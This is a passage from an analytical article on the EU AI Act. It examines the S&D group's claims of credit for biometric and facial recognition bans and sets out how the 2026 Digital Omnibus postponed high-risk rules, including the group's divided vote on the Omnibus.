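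The group's best-known priority was a full ban on live facial recognition in public spaces. In 2021 the Commission had proposed banning police use of live remote biometric identification, except to find victims, prevent serious threats or identify suspects wanted for any of 32 types of offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Parliament removed the exceptions in June 2023 and extended the ban to everyone, including private companies. The negotiators restored exceptions that December.

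The restored exceptions are tighter than the Commission's. They cover suspects in 16 types of offence, provided the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Police may use a live system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. A court or an independent authority must approve the use beforehand, although in an emergency police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, and they can use the exceptions only where national law permits it.

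The final ban on live facial recognition applies only to law enforcement. It does not cover shops or stadiums, though data protection law still restricts their use of the technology. The rules for searching recordings are also weaker than Parliament wanted. Parliament would have required a court's approval in advance and limited the searches to serious crimes. The Act lets police apply for approval up to 48 hours after starting a search, and they need no approval for the first identification of a suspect if it is based on objective facts linked to the offence.

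"Without making any concessions" is therefore wrong as a description of the negotiations. Benifei's sentence was about defending the principle that fundamental rights deserve strong protection, and on a generous reading S&D never abandoned it. But "We delivered what we promised!" is unqualified, and the group delivered less than it had announced on unions, emotion recognition and live biometric identification.

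Vitanov was more careful in the chamber, where he listed "stricter safeguards" on remote biometric identification among Parliament's achievements but did not claim a full ban. The tighter exceptions support his argument that any shortcomings were "not because the European Parliament didn't fight". Svenja Hahn of Renew likewise credited Parliament with securing important legal hurdles. Clara Ponsatí blamed the Council for introducing the exceptions, although the Commission's proposal had already contained similar ones.

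### Whose achievement it was

The press release on the day of the vote credited S&D with the three bans, but the day before, Benifei had credited Parliament as a whole. "Thanks to us, the European Parliament", he told the chamber in Italian, before listing the same bans. He thanked Tudorache and the other groups' negotiators, and said they had achieved so much because Parliament's team had stayed united.

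The history of the text supports his speech. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained none of the three bans. It also lacked a general duty for deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights, a right to an explanation and a link to collective redress. Parliament's position of June 2023 included all of these, so Parliament has a good claim to credit for them. Its claim to the labelling rules is weaker, because the Commission had already proposed that users disclose deepfakes.

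Other groups claimed many of the same results. Hahn said she had fought for stronger rules on predictive policing and on biometric identification from recordings. Kim van Sparrentak, speaking for the Greens, was proud of the limits on predictive policing and facial recognition, and said people would always get an answer to questions about certain government decisions. She also said members had bridged their differences "from left to right".

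Groups on the right also claimed credit for parts of the Act. Kosma Złotowski said the European Conservatives and Reformists had secured their priorities, including an exemption for research and lighter burdens on small firms. Jean-Lin Lacapelle of the far-right Identity and Democracy group welcomed police use of AI to search for kidnapping victims and investigate terrorist threats, and said his group had contributed to it. S&D had tried to keep live facial recognition out of such searches.

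Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the Act, called the rules on general-purpose models an initiative of Parliament, its rapporteurs and its shadow rapporteurs. His statement is better evidence than a group's praise for itself, although he was addressing members whose votes he wanted. S&D gets only a share of that credit, since the shadow rapporteurs came from every group. The Council had included general-purpose AI in its position in December 2022, but it left the detailed duties to a later act.

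S&D could claim sole credit for a protection only if the group had proposed it and pushed it through against the other negotiators' resistance or indifference. The rules for workers are the most likely candidate, because S&D emphasised them in both 2023 and 2024. But Parliament as a whole had adopted the demand for union consultation, and the most far-reaching part was dropped in the negotiations. S&D's votes mattered most clearly in June 2023, when they helped defeat the EPP's exceptions to the ban on live biometric identification, but the ban without those exceptions did not make it into the final law.

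### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus changed the timetable for several protections S&D had advertised. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended article on dates, which keeps the dates for the original bans but postpones the main rules on high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament, those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in products covered by EU safety law. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

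| Protection | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Limits on crime prediction, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | Apply since 2 February 2025 |
| Ban, with exceptions, on live biometric identification by police | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| Collective redress | Available since 27 July 2026 |
| Disclosure of deepfakes and some AI-generated text | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
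| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | Applies since 2 August 2026, or since 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market in August |
| Right to an explanation | Applies on paper since 2 August 2026 |
| Information for workers and unions | Postponed to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Fundamental rights impact assessments | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |

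The right to an explanation in Article 86 is outside the postponed part of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Until then, deployers may have no enforceable duty to give an explanation to someone who asks for one.

The delay may also permanently weaken some protections. EDRi points out that systems that reach the market before the new deadline may avoid the full duties unless someone substantially modifies them, which gives companies a reason to launch early. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make such older systems comply. The Omnibus also moves AI in machinery from the Act's general high-risk regime into the separate machinery rules, so the duty to inform workers may not apply to some factory systems.

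Impact assessments remain compulsory, but deployers may refer to relevant parts of a data protection assessment they have already done. EDRi and its partners accept that this could avoid duplication, but worry that deployers will skip questions beyond data protection, even though AI can harm people's rights without processing personal data. They also object that providers who declare a listed system not to be high-risk no longer have to publish their reasons.

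The Omnibus did add protections. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies may still market image generators that have adequate safeguards against such use.

### How S&D voted on the delay

S&D at first rejected any reopening, modification or simplification of the Act. Stieffatre's *Social Democrats in European Parliament up in arms against European Commission's desire* reports that the group took this position in a letter it made public on 11 November 2025, eight days before the Commission proposed the Omnibus. S&D also wrote that it would be irresponsible to lower the level of protection.

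This time the group held neither of the two lead posts on the bill, which went to Arba Kokalari of the EPP and Michael McNamara of Renew. Parliament's negotiators reached a deal with the Council on 7 May 2026. EDRi and its partners urged members to reject it and warned politicians against "presenting limited damage control as victories", though they welcomed the fact that the deal kept a public registration duty the Commission had wanted to delete.

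Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists 114 S&D members in favour, 4 against, 11 abstaining and 7 not voting. The group's agreement index was about 0.83, down from 0.99 in March 2024. Szczepanski's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that some French Socialists abstained and others voted against. The group totals do not show how Benifei voted.

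Members who voted in favour did not necessarily support the delay, because they again faced a single vote on a negotiated package that combined it with the new bans. Rejecting the package could also have left the high-risk rules to take effect in August, before the technical standards were ready. Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the Greens and The Left accused the EU of having "yielded to blackmail" but welcomed the ban on intimate images. Of the 46 Greens who took part, 35 voted for the deal.

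The Omnibus would still have passed, by 309 to 171, if all 114 S&D MEPs who voted for it had voted against it and nobody else had changed sides.

Four months later the group described its position differently. In a note to its press release of 22 October 2026, *S&Ds on AI governance*, it said it had fought to defend the AI Act and "opposed deregulation disguised as simplification in the AI Omnibus". That fits the letter of November 2025, but 88 per cent of the S&D members who took part in the final vote on the Omnibus had supported it. In the release, Alex Agius Saliba, an S&D vice-president who had voted for the Omnibus in June, repeated the 2024 promise that people's rights would be protected however the technology evolved.
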